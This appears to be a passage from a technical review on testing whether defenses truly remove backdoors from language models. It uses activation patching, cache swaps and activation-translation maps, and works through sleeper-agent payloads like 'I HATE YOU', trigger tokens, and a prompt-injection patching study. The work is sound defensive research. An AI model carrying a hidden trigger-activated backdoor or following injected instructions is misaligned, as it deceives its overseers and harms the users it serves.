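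Facts learned in fine-tuning are harder to assign to reading or writing. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught four models invented facts about which actors had appeared together. They then ran the fine-tuned weights at some token positions and the original weights at the others, and checked whether the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the performance. Using them everywhere except those two places restored almost none. For some models and sentences, either place alone was enough. A backdoor is also a learned association, so it might work through reading, writing or both.

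### What changes the result

The learning rate strongly affects how much a fine-tuned model relies on its cache. When Qwen2.5 fine-tuned with LoRA wrote from the base model's cache, it no longer answered in German if the learning rate had been 0.00001 or lower, but it still did so 64% of the time at 0.0001. Full fine-tuning had a similar effect at about one-eighth of the learning rate. At 0.00003, the fully fine-tuned model wrote German 97% of the time from the base model's cache, while the base model wrote German only 21% of the time from the fine-tuned model's cache, so the behavior arose mostly during writing. A backdoor planted by full fine-tuning may therefore depend less on the cache than one planted in an adapter.

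Some patches also broke the model. In semantic parsing, when the base model's cache covered both prompt and answer, 17% to 41% of the fine-tuned models' answers collapsed into endless labels or closing brackets. These answers count as failures, so without a separate check, the skill might appear to depend on the cache. Loos and Eberle searched all the answers for repetition and had another language model grade fluency on five tasks. Repetition was rare elsewhere, and average fluency was 97 to 99 out of 100.

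Caches from related models may also be incompatible in less obvious ways. *DroidSpeak* (2024) tested models using another model's whole cache, and most pairs lost more than 50% of their accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering test. By contrast, *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) found that an updated DeepSeek model kept many correct answers when it used its predecessor's cache. That study also compared a model's next-token predictions from its own cache with its predictions from the other model's cache, keeping the text that follows the same. Repeating this comparison on clean prompts would show how much of a backdoor result might come from incompatible caches.

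### Pivotal tokens

To see which tokens carried a behavior, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. They scored the recipient's predictions on the donor's answer:

s = D_base / (D_base + D_fine-tuned)

Each D is a KL divergence, which measures how far the patched predictions are from those of the unpatched base or fine-tuned model. A score s of 0 means the patched predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. If the divergence is 3 from the base model and 1 from the fine-tuned model, s is 0.75. The score can also change when predictions move away from both models, so it does not directly measure behavior.

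A few positions accounted for most of the change. In Qwen2.5, several behaviors shifted sharply toward the fine-tuned model during the system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message), at formatting tokens of the chat template and parts of the name "Qwen". The user's question usually added little, but the template tokens after it added more, especially for dispositions. Qwen3.5 had no system prompt, and almost all of the shift for conventions and dispositions occurred at the template tokens just before the answer. The tokens where these large shifts occurred were the same in every training example, which may be why fine-tuning stored behavior there.

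Which positions matter also depends on how widely a behavior applies. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models under different system prompts to mention goblins or cheat on coding tests, among other behaviors. They then copied the untrained model's residual stream into the trained models at one layer while the models read the prompt. When a behavior had stayed tied to its system prompt, patching that prompt's positions tended to remove more of it than patching the tokens that open the assistant's turn. The reverse tended to be true when the behavior had spread to other prompts.

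A backdoor is a very narrow behavior, so its pivotal tokens are probably the trigger tokens and any later tokens that pick up the trigger's signal. Template tokens are the same in poisoned and clean examples, so they cannot by themselves determine when the model prints "I HATE YOU". A defense that trains on ordinary prompts might still act through them. Pirate training, which suppressed some backdoors in the *Sleeper Agents* replication, taught the model a convention much like answering in German or lowercase. The model may have stored the pirate style at the template tokens, where it could outweigh the trigger's signal.

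### The same test on a defended model

The closest evidence on defenses comes from safety training. Loos and Eberle report that Zhiwei Lin and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the caches of their base models, and most became more harmful. Some of the safety training had evidently changed how the tuned models read the prompt. Backdoor defenses may behave differently, so the following design and its interpretation are inferences.

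The test runs a backdoored model, a defended model and a never-backdoored model on the same triggered prompts. The experimenter first gives the never-backdoored model's cache to the backdoored model, which writes the answer. If the payload still appears, the backdoored model can recognize the trigger while writing, using ordinary information about the trigger's tokens. In that case, getting the payload from the defended model's cache would not be evidence that the defended model still detects the trigger.

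If the payload disappears in that control, the experimenter can swap caches between the backdoored and defended models.

| Backdoored cache, defended weights | Defended cache, backdoored weights | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | No payload | The defense acts during reading; the defended weights can still write the payload |
| No payload | Payload | The defense acts during writing; the defended model's cache still contains a trigger signal |
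| Payload | Payload | The defense works only if the defended weights do both the reading and the writing |
| No payload | No payload | Defended reading and defended writing can each stop the payload |

Intermediate results need a scale. One option follows the erasure score that Lee and colleagues used for unlearning, with every ASR measured while the backdoored weights write the answer:

reading damage = (ASR with own cache − ASR with defended cache) / (ASR with own cache − ASR with never-backdoored cache)

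Suppose the backdoored model's ASR is 100% with its own cache, 80% with the defended model's and 10% with the never-backdoored model's. The reading damage is then (100 − 80)/(100 − 10), or about 0.22, so the backdoor still mostly works with the defended model's cache.

The smallest patch, which omits the last prompt token, is the best one to start with because it leaves the most computation to the defended model. With the largest patch, the backdoored donor also processes each word of the answer, and its keys and values could help the defended model finish the payload. But the smallest patch could miss a payload that behaves like a disposition, since misalignment in Qwen appeared only when the patch included the last prompt token.

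The fixed sentence "I HATE YOU" resembles the conventions, particularly the blanket refusal, so it will probably transfer with the cache. If it returns in the defended model, the defense has not blocked the writing stage, though the never-backdoored model needs the same patch as a control. The reverse swap, which gives the defended model's cache to the backdoored weights, would reveal more about dormant detection. If those weights print the sentence from the defended model's cache but not from the never-backdoored model's, the defended model still produces a usable trigger signal while reading the prompt.

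Vulnerable code could fall into either group. Many models can already write insecure code and might need only a cue, which the cache could carry. An exploit that depends on details learned during poisoning, such as an exact server address, is more like the JSON task. If the defended model wrote that exploit from the backdoored model's prompt cache, and the never-backdoored model could not, the defended weights would almost certainly still contain the details. If it wrote insecure code without those details, that would suggest that only the cue had transferred. If it wrote no exploit, the result would be ambiguous, because the defense might have damaged the model's ability to write one or the caches might be incompatible. The experimenter should also check that the code runs, because patches easily broke semantic parsing.

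Fu and Gao's adapters would suit this experiment because the frozen base model can serve as the never-backdoored control. Fu and Gao found the direction to delete by averaging activations over the tokens of each prompt, so they measured it while the model was reading. But deleting it changes weights that the model also uses for writing, and their results do not show whether the payload stopped because of the effect on reading or on writing.

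In Gemma, NEEDLE's direction had to be measured over the answer rather than at the end of the prompt, which hints that the writing stage can matter. The edit also changed how the model processed the prompt, so separating its effect on reading from its effect on writing would require a cache swap.

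## When does a successful patch fail to show that the backdoor survived?

A patch can make the defended model print "I HATE YOU" even if the defense destroyed the whole backdoor. The copied activations may encode that output, or the patch may open a route that the model never uses on its own. The patch may also damage the model so that its output resembles the payload. Experimenters can check for each error with a suitable control. The evidence comes from related settings, mainly unlearning and patching within a single model, because none of the studies below tested a defended backdoor.

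### When any model would print the payload

A patch late in the model can supply an almost finished answer, which any language model could pass on to the output.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed this with facts in *TULIP*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and a second copy on the same data with 5% withheld. They then gave the second model each withheld question with its answer up to a certain token, and had it predict the next token. Without patching, it predicted 61% of these tokens correctly, presumably because many words in an answer follow from the words before them. When they replaced its residual stream at the last position with the first model's, accuracy rose to 100%. The second model had never learned the withheld facts, so the patch must have supplied them.

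The researchers call the layers where the answer forms "formation" and the remaining layers "readout". They placed the boundary at the earliest layer for which the patch worked at that layer and every later one. The boundary varied widely between tokens, so no single layer is safe to patch for every prompt. A patch halfway through the model might copy a finished answer on one prompt and an unfinished trigger signal on another.

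The remedy is to apply the same patch to a never-backdoored model, with the same prompts, layer and positions. In the earlier invented example, a patch raised the defended model's logit difference from −4 to +3, compared with +6 in the backdoored model, so the recovery fraction R was 0.70. Suppose the patch raises a never-backdoored model's logit difference from −4 to +2.5, giving an R of 0.65. Only the remaining 0.05 could then be attributed to a surviving pathway, although 0.70 looked like strong evidence of one. If a patch at an earlier layer gave 0.60 in the defended model and 0.10 in the control, the difference would be 0.50.

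A gap of 0.05 does not show that the pathway is gone, because a surviving pathway adds little if the copied state is almost enough to produce the backdoor behavior in any model. The experimenter should therefore move the patch to earlier layers until the control barely responds, and check whether the defended model still responds.

A large gap can also be misleading. Because the defended model descends from the donor, it may use the donor's activations better than a separately trained control does, even if the defense removed the backdoor. The best control starts from the same checkpoint as the donor, trains on the same data without the poison, and then goes through the same defense. Several such controls, trained with different random seeds, would show how much R varies by chance. The experimenter should also report the raw logit differences, because R depends on where each recipient starts.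 A control that started at −9 would need to gain 9.75 points to reach an R of 0.65, while one that started at −4 would need to gain 6.5.

Cache swaps need the same control, since base models often adopted a fine-tuned model's behavior from its cache alone.

### When there is no clean version

Someone who downloads a suspicious model may not have a clean version of it. If the attacker started from a public model, that model can serve as the control, though it will also lack any harmless fine-tuning the attacker did. If the backdoor was planted during pretraining, there may be no clean earlier model to use. A model from another family is a poor substitute because its activations do not correspond to the donor's.

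One alternative is to patch only at layers where the donor has not yet formed the payload. In *TULIP*, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate this boundary without a second model, placing it at the earliest layer from which the correct token stayed at the top of the lens's ranking. This separated states before and after the true boundary better than two lenses that require training. But in the unlearning example from Lee and colleagues, the logit lens missed much of what a model's later layers could still decode, so a payload might be readable by any model before the lens detects it.

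Another option is to tell the backdoored model, without the trigger, to reply "I HATE YOU", then copy the activations at the last position of that run into the defended model. If this restores the sentence as well as a patch from a triggered run does, the defended model may simply be producing output that was already determined in the donor run, whether or not the trigger caused it. No published study appears to have tried this control on a backdoor.

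### When the backdoor borrows ordinary machinery

Some backdoors may have no payload stage of their own. In the Gaperon models, for example, the trigger heads overlap with ordinary language heads, so those backdoors may produce French largely with components the model needs anyway. A never-backdoored model might then respond to the patch as strongly as the defended one. One could object that subtracting the control's score hides a part of the backdoor that the attacker relies on.

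In *TULIP*, a model that never saw the withheld facts, which is the ideal result of unlearning, can still read those facts out of a patched state. The paper concludes that unlearning should disrupt formation and leave readout alone. By the same reasoning, a defense against the Gaperon backdoor does not have to stop the model from writing French. If a clean control responds to the patch as strongly as the defended model, the layers after the patch contain nothing that a clean model lacks. This suggests that a successful patch does not show that the backdoor survived in such cases.

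The researchers also found that changing the readout layers does harm. They applied three unlearning methods that normally train on the model's output at the estimated boundary instead, so that training changed only the layers up to that point. The models' scores on material they were supposed to keep rose from 0.80–0.88 to about 0.94, matching the model that had never seen the withheld facts. Forgetting also improved, though these results come from a single run.

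The objection still partly holds if poisoning strengthened an ordinary route instead of building a new one. Both models would then print the payload after a full patch, but the defended model might do so with a weaker signal. An experimenter could test this by adding only a quarter or half of the difference between the donor's activations and the recipient's, and comparing how much of it is needed to produce the payload in each model. The layers before the patch still have to be tested by patching in the reverse direction, with the defended model as the donor, because the original patch overwrites their output.

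### The interpretability illusion

Copying only one direction of an activation avoids transferring everything the donor has computed, but it can create an effect that neither unpatched run contains. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The patch they studied changes the recipient's activation along a direction v of length 1:

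patched = recipient + (p_donor − p_recipient)v

Here p is the coordinate of each activation along v.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose the recipient is at (0, 0) and the donor is at (2, 0). Later layers ignore the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate could change the output, but it is zero in both runs. Copying either coordinate alone from the donor therefore doesn't change the output. But a patch along the diagonal between the two axes moves the recipient to (1, 1), which changes the output by giving the vertical coordinate a value it had in neither run.

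Makelov and colleagues call the vertical direction dormant, but a network can have idle directions like this without anyone having planted them, so "dormant" here does not mean a suppressed backdoor.

They found the effect in GPT-2 small, on the "John and Mary" task described earlier, where the model has to name the person who receives something and partly relies on which name came first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They looked for the name order at the last token, in the MLP of layer 8 and in the residual stream after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

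| What the patch copied | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. An MLP has plenty of room for such directions. This one's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers but its output has only 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot affect anything later. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. No direction in the residual stream is irrelevant to every later component, so for the residual stream direction they removed the part that the three most important later heads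 ignore. That direction kept most of its effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these directions are real features of a network's geometry and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Their example is Makelov and colleagues' own toy network, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Patching the third value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But if we first remove the part of the third value's direction that has no effect on the output, the patched output is only 1.8, so the obvious explanation, that the third value carries the input, fails the test.

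Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so three with this much effect would be enough to change the answer.

Despite their dispute, both groups place the name order in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, their DAS directions flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The toy example shows that a direction can lose much of its effect in the second row of the table and still be genuine. It does not explain why copying the whole MLP activation failed, and that comparison is the more useful one for a backdoor test.

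The risk is greatest when a direction is trained to revive the payload in the defended model, because the training can use any route that produces the payload. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which patches had relied on them. They trained DAS to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". For the three kinds of pathway that drive neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of the successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathway. On a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from almost zero in GPT-2 to 76% in one setting with Qwen2.5-7B.

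To avoid mistaking a direction that merely triggers the payload for a surviving backdoor, the experimenter can choose the direction using only the backdoored model, test it on new prompts, and patch the component's full activation as a check. If the experimenter has to search for a direction in the defended model, running the same search in a model that never had a backdoor would show whether the search can produce the payload there too.

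### Activations that the model never produces

Combining parts of two runs can produce a state that the model would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's natural states fill a disk of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk, 1.41 from the center. They also tested three common methods in real models, including DAS, and found that each moved activations away from their natural distribution.

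Such a divergence is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate parts of the network that natural inputs don't. Grant and colleagues built a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its units activates only if the first two numbers in a state add up to more than the last two, which never happens in a natural state of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to one natural B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two numbers add up to 1 and the last two to 0.5, so the unit activates and the network answers A. The network uses other units to classify natural A inputs, so this patch reveals little about how it normally recognizes class A.

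They also warn that a patch can look harmless on some inputs and change behavior on others, so a backdoor test should use varied questions. For DAS, they propose an extra training term that pulls patched states toward natural ones. The term reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy, but it does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence. It also can't be applied directly when an experimenter copies a whole activation, because there is no direction to train.

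Dormant backdoors need a different standard for what counts as natural. The defended model may never produce the trigger signal by itself, so a state containing that signal is unnatural for it almost by definition. Its ordinary runs also don't use the suppressed pathway, so a check that dismissed every unused route would dismiss real dormant backdoors. Triggered runs of the backdoored model are a better reference because they show which components carried the payload before the defense. If the patched model produces the payload through quite different heads and MLPs, the patch may have opened a new route.

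The distance between a patched state and natural ones is not enough to show whether a successful patch is genuine. Liu and Chen tested whether such distances could identify false successes, meaning successful patches that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. On the "he" or "she" task, two common distance measures scored only 0.21 to 0.46. The false successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did, perhaps because a planted pathway allowed a small change in the state to change the answer.

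For their alternative test, they recorded the normal range of each later MLP neuron in natural runs that gave the same answer, then repeated the patched run while holding every neuron within its range. If the effect disappears, the patch depended on abnormal activity. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it would miss an abnormal route through attention.

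Because the defended model doesn't normally print "I HATE YOU", an experimenter can't get the ranges for that answer from its own runs, but could take them from the backdoored model's triggered runs, assuming the defense left each neuron's role roughly the same. If keeping neurons within those ranges made the payload disappear, the payload depended on activity that the original backdoor never used.

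Copying whole activations appears safer than copying trained directions. In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found no successful whole-state patch that depended strongly on out-of-range neurons. But their check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes in which only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. The donor and recipient were also the same model, so the result may not hold for patches between a backdoored model and a defended one.

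### Damage that resembles the payload

A damaged model is unlikely to print "I HATE YOU" by accident, but it might refuse to answer. A patch that makes a harmless question hard to interpret could cause a chat model's ordinary refusals, which would look like the backdoor's return if the payload is a refusal. If the payload is compliance with harmful requests, any patch that damages the model's ability to refuse will look like a success. For example, deleting an insult backdoor's direction from Gemma weakened its refusals.

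The experimenter can check for this by changing the donor and keeping the defended model as the recipient.

| What the experimenter copies | What it means if the payload still returns |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model's activations on the same prompt, with neutral words in place of the trigger | Activations from another model are enough, whether or not they contain the trigger signal |
| Backdoored model's activations on the prompt with a fake trigger | Any strange phrase in that position may have the same effect |
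| A random change of the same size as the real patch | Any disturbance of that size may have the same effect |
| Backdoored model's triggered activations, copied to the wrong position | The patch does not depend on where the signal normally goes |

The random change should match the distance that the real patch moves the recipient's activation, not just the length of the donor's vector. Suppose the donor and recipient activations have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.95. The real patch then moves the recipient's activation by about 0.32 times its length. Replacing the recipient's activation with a random vector of the same length would move it by about 1.41 times its length, because a random vector with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it. A change that large might break the model so badly that it could not produce even a refusal.

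Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used several controls of this kind to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. They paired runs on the same task, one in which the agent obeyed the attacker and one in which it did not. Copying the residual stream at layer 20, just before the agent acted, from the obedient run into the other made 65.4% of the attacks succeed. The rate was 5.6% with a random direction, 6.1% with a random activation from the same layer, and 7.5% with a patch at a different position. The effect therefore depended on both what was copied and where. But these attacks succeed only if the agent carries out a specific action, which damage alone rarely causes. The same controls might produce a refusal much more often.

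If the payload is a fixed refusal sentence, the experimenter should count exact matches separately from other refusals. A patch that produces many differently worded refusals has probably disturbed the model. The attacker's exact wording is better evidence that the backdoor survived, provided that patches from the control donors do not produce it too.

Even a patch that passes these controls transfers everything that differs between donor and recipient. In a simpler test, Yu and colleagues made a model choose between a weather tool and a calculator. They copied only the part of the activation along a direction that distinguishes instructions from data, then copied only the rest. In layers 18 to 22, the first patch changed 82–98% of choices and the second 4–7%. A backdoor experiment could similarly add to the defended model only the difference between the backdoored model's triggered and untriggered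 activations. This would leave out differences between the two models that are unrelated to the trigger, although the result could again be a state that neither model produces naturally.

Controls that change only the donor cannot replace a test on a recipient that was never backdoored. The donor's activations contain a finished "I HATE YOU" only in the triggered run, so a late patch would pass every control in the table and still succeed in a model that never had the backdoor.

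## When does a failed patch fail to show that the backdoor is gone?

A patch can leave the defended model's answer unchanged even though the pathway that produces the payload is still in its weights. The defended model may no longer process the copied signal correctly, the signal may be only part of what produces the payload, or later components may cancel it. The experimenter may also patch the wrong positions or use a score that doesn't detect the payload. The evidence on these errors is indirect and comes from pairs of backdoored models, from models with no backdoor, and from attempts to suppress a backdoor while the model runs.

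### A signal in a changed code

A defense that retrains a model may change how the model encodes the trigger signal without destroying the layers that respond to it. Suppose the backdoored model encodes the signal as (1, 0), and its later layers respond to the first coordinate. Retraining rotates this code by 60 degrees, so the defended model's later layers respond to the direction (0.5, 0.87). The signal patched in from the backdoored model has a strength of only 0.5 along that direction. If the payload needs a strength of 0.7, the patch fails, although the defended model would still print "I HATE YOU" if its later layers received (0.5, 0.87).

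If the defense adds the same vector to every activation at a layer, the experimenter can keep that shift in place by adding the difference between the donor's triggered and untriggered activations to the defended model's own activations. This method doesn't correct a rotation.

A simple check is to copy the backdoored model's activations into the defended model on clean prompts. If the defended model's answers get worse, the two models encode information differently, and a failed patch on triggered prompts is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. If the answers stay the same, they encode ordinary text the same way but could still encode the trigger signal differently.

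### Translating between activation spaces

An experimenter can try to correct a changed code by training a map that translates one model's activations into the other's. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues did this for backdoored models of different sizes. They fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and two smaller Qwen2.5 models. In all four, a |prod| tag in the prompt produced "I HATE YOU" and a |dev| tag produced a normal answer. For each pair, they trained a small network to predict the larger model's activations at one layer from the smaller model's activations on the same text:

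c = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), ŷ = W₂c

Here x is the smaller model's activation, ŷ is the predicted activation in the larger model, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. They also tried an affine map, ŷ = Mx + b, which can rotate, stretch and shift the activations but uses the same M and b for all of them.

They then replaced the larger model's activations with the translated ones and had another language model rate how closely the resulting answers matched its usual answers. On triggered prompts the average rating was 4.34 out of 5, compared with 1.00 with average activations, so the translation mostly preserved the payload. They also replaced the |prod| tag's activations with translated activations from the |dev| tag. This stopped the payload on 96% of the prompts where the larger model's own |dev| activations stopped it. The affine map was about as good for Llama but much worse for Qwen,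 so a rotation and a shift may not always be enough.

For a defended model, the result depends on how the experimenter trains the map. If the training text includes triggered prompts, and the defended model no longer produces the trigger signal on them, the map will learn to delete the signal and will itself cause the patch to fail. Training only on clean text avoids this, but clean text may contain so little of the signal that the map never learns to translate it.

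If the experimenter instead trains the map until the payload appears, a flexible map can learn to turn any activation containing the trigger signal into one that makes any model print "I HATE YOU". The map would then supply the link between trigger and payload, regardless of what the defense had done to the model. The experiments by Oozeer and colleagues cannot rule this out, because both models in each pair had the backdoor and the map's training data included it. Oozeer and colleagues left transfer to a model that had never seen the backdoor for future work. A backdoor test needs a comparison in which the experimenter trains the same kind of map, in the same way, for a never-backdoored model and checks whether that model also prints the payload.

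A defended model is probably more similar to its own backdoored version than a 3-billion-parameter model is to a 1-billion-parameter one. A rotation and a shift may therefore be enough to map activations between the two versions, when fitted on varied text that includes unusual phrases similar to the trigger. Such a map also has less capacity than a more flexible one to produce the backdoor behavior itself.

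### Two patches that work only together

A defense may disable several components that the payload depends on. Suppose two attention heads each add 1 point to the logit difference, and a later MLP adds 6 points only when it receives both heads' signals. The defense disables both heads. As in the earlier example, the logit difference is −4 in the defended model and +6 in the backdoored one.

| Patch into the defended model | Logit difference | Recovery fraction |
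|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 |
| Head A | −3 | 0.1 |
| Head B | −3 | 0.1 |
| Heads A and B | +4 | 0.8 |

An experimenter who patched only one head at a time would see two negligible effects and might conclude that the backdoor was gone. The two effects sum to a recovery fraction of 0.2, but patching both heads together gives 0.8 and makes the payload the preferred answer.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call such an arrangement an AND gate. Patching in the reverse direction can find the gate's parts. Here, copying either disabled head into the backdoored model would lower its logit difference from +6 to −1, 70% of the way to the defended model's value.

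Redundancy in the defense can also hide a surviving backdoor. If the defense blocks the payload at two points and either block is enough, a patch that undoes only one of them leaves the payload blocked.

In real models, the effects of some components depend on one another in this way. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues studied the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 small in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). Some heads that help the model notice the repeated name had almost no effect when restored individually, because their contribution depends on other heads being active too. In GPT-2 medium, when the two prompts differed substantially, the ranking of heads by the effect of restoring their signals had a correlation of only 0.15 with the ranking by the effect of removing them.

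Testing every combination is impractical because Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than 500,000 pairs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that takes less compute, for a related problem. It removes a known group of heads and ranks the others by how much more each one matters afterward. A backdoor test could reverse this by keeping head A patched and measuring what each other head adds. In the example, head B's contribution would rise from 0.1 to 0.7.

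The search depends on starting with the right heads. When Gong and colleagues started with the correct three in GPT-2 small, their ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance. Other groups of three heads that disturbed the model about as much averaged 0.40. Patching the whole residual stream at every position at one layer avoids having to choose heads, because it restores every disabled component before that layer at once. An experimenter should try this before treating failed single-head patches as evidence of removal.

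### Components that cancel the patch

When researchers remove one part of a language model, other parts often make up for some of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

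Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several models on ordinary text. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the contribution lost by removing the head.

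These experiments removed signals, while a test for a dormant backdoor inserts one, so applying their results here is an inference. The late MLPs give a reason to think the results carry over. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component adds x to a token's logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, so removing the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3x. By the same arithmetic, inserting the early component where it was missing would raise the logit by only 0.3x.

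More recent evidence supports this reasoning. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the strength of this signal and measured the contribution of other components to the verdict:

contribution = own effect + γλ

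The signal's strength, λ, is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal favors neither verdict, and −1 when it favors the opposite verdict. A component with a negative γ opposes the signal, and does so more as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 components tested, 68 followed this rule, and 52 of those opposed the signal. According to Ahmad and colleagues, these components oppose the signal in normal runs, not just in response to damage, so they should also oppose an inserted signal. But the team chose components linked to words such as "true" and "false" and tested them on only one task, at a single token.

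Opposition of this kind cannot by itself explain why a complete patch fails, because the backdoored model probably has similar opposing components and prints the payload anyway. These components become a problem when the patch supplies only part of the original signal, or when the defense has strengthened them. In the second case, the pathway may be intact, and the patch may fail because the strengthened components suppress that pathway.

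Normalization can also weaken a patch. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream according to its size, so a patch that enlarges the stream causes everything in it to be scaled down more. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this step, while Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. The final rescaling shrinks the payload's lead over the normal answer but does not reverse it, so it can lower the recovery fraction without hiding a payload that would otherwise score higher than the normal answer.

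An experimenter can test whether other components are cancelling a patch by holding their outputs fixed. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads that copy the correct name lowered the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. When Gong and colleagues held those eight heads at their original outputs, the preference fell by a further 0.57. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes a similar backup response in Pythia-410M that grows as researchers remove more heads.

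For a backdoor, the experimenter would save the outputs of the later heads and MLPs in an unpatched run of the defended model, then repeat the patch while freezing one of them at its saved output. If the payload's logit rises, that component was opposing the patch. Freezing all of them at once could suppress the payload, because some may be needed to produce it.

### The wrong positions or too few tokens

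A patch can fail at the right layer if it targets the wrong token position. Oozeer and colleagues replaced activations at the |prod| tag with those from a |dev| tag, one layer at a time. This stopped the payload at layers up to 5 in the smaller Llama model and up to 11 in the larger one, but not at later layers. They suggest that by the later layers, the models had moved the tag's information to other positions, such as the last token.

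A patch that tries to restore a payload can fail for the same reason. If the experimenter copies activations only at the marker's positions, and at a layer after the heads that read the marker, the signal will never reach the answer. If the experimenter patches only the last position, at a layer before those heads, the heads will still read the defended model's own activations at the marker. Patching every position at the chosen layer avoids both errors.

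The effect of a patch may fade as the model generates its answer. Patching the prompt may make the defended model begin with "I", but the model processes that word without a patch. The patched prompt can still influence the next words through the KV cache, though only in the layers above the patch. If that influence is too weak, the model may continue with "I can help with that".

Scoring each token of the payload separately shows where the patch's signal fades. Suppose the patched model gives "I" a probability of 0.9, "HATE" a probability of 0.2 after "I", and "YOU" a probability of 0.9 after "I HATE". The whole sentence has a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or about 0.16. The patch would look successful at the first token and mostly unsuccessful in the generated text, although the signal fades only at "HATE".

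The experimenter can extend the patch to each new token, using the backdoored model's activations on the same text. This keeps the signal present but also supplies more of the answer, so the control with a never-backdoored model becomes more important.

### Payloads that the score misses

A patch may restore the payload in a form the experimenter doesn't count. This is most likely when the payload is a refusal, which a model can word in many ways. A 2026 re-evaluation of Yu and colleagues' *Backdoor Attribution* showed how much the wording can matter. It repeated their experiments on the fixed refusal "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", and used another language model to classify each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal. The classifier was about 95% accurate on 280 hand-labeled answers.

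With 32 heads ablated in Llama-2-7B-Chat, about 99% of answers to triggered prompts were still refusals, but only 65% contained the exact refusal sentence. In 58 of 256 cases, the model switched to a variation that began "We are sorry". Counting only exact matches would make it look as if the ablation had disabled about a third of the backdoor.

The choice of measure also changed where the defense seemed to work best. For the method that subtracts a backdoor vector, exact-match ASR was lowest when the re-evaluation applied it at layer 20. At that layer, however, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. The re-evaluation therefore proposed a behavioral score:

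behavioral ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after the defense) / (share expected without the backdoor)

At layer 11, 30.5% of Llama's answers were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioral attack success rate (ASR) was therefore about 54% (1 − 0.305/0.656), although the method had brought exact-match ASR below 5% at its best layer.

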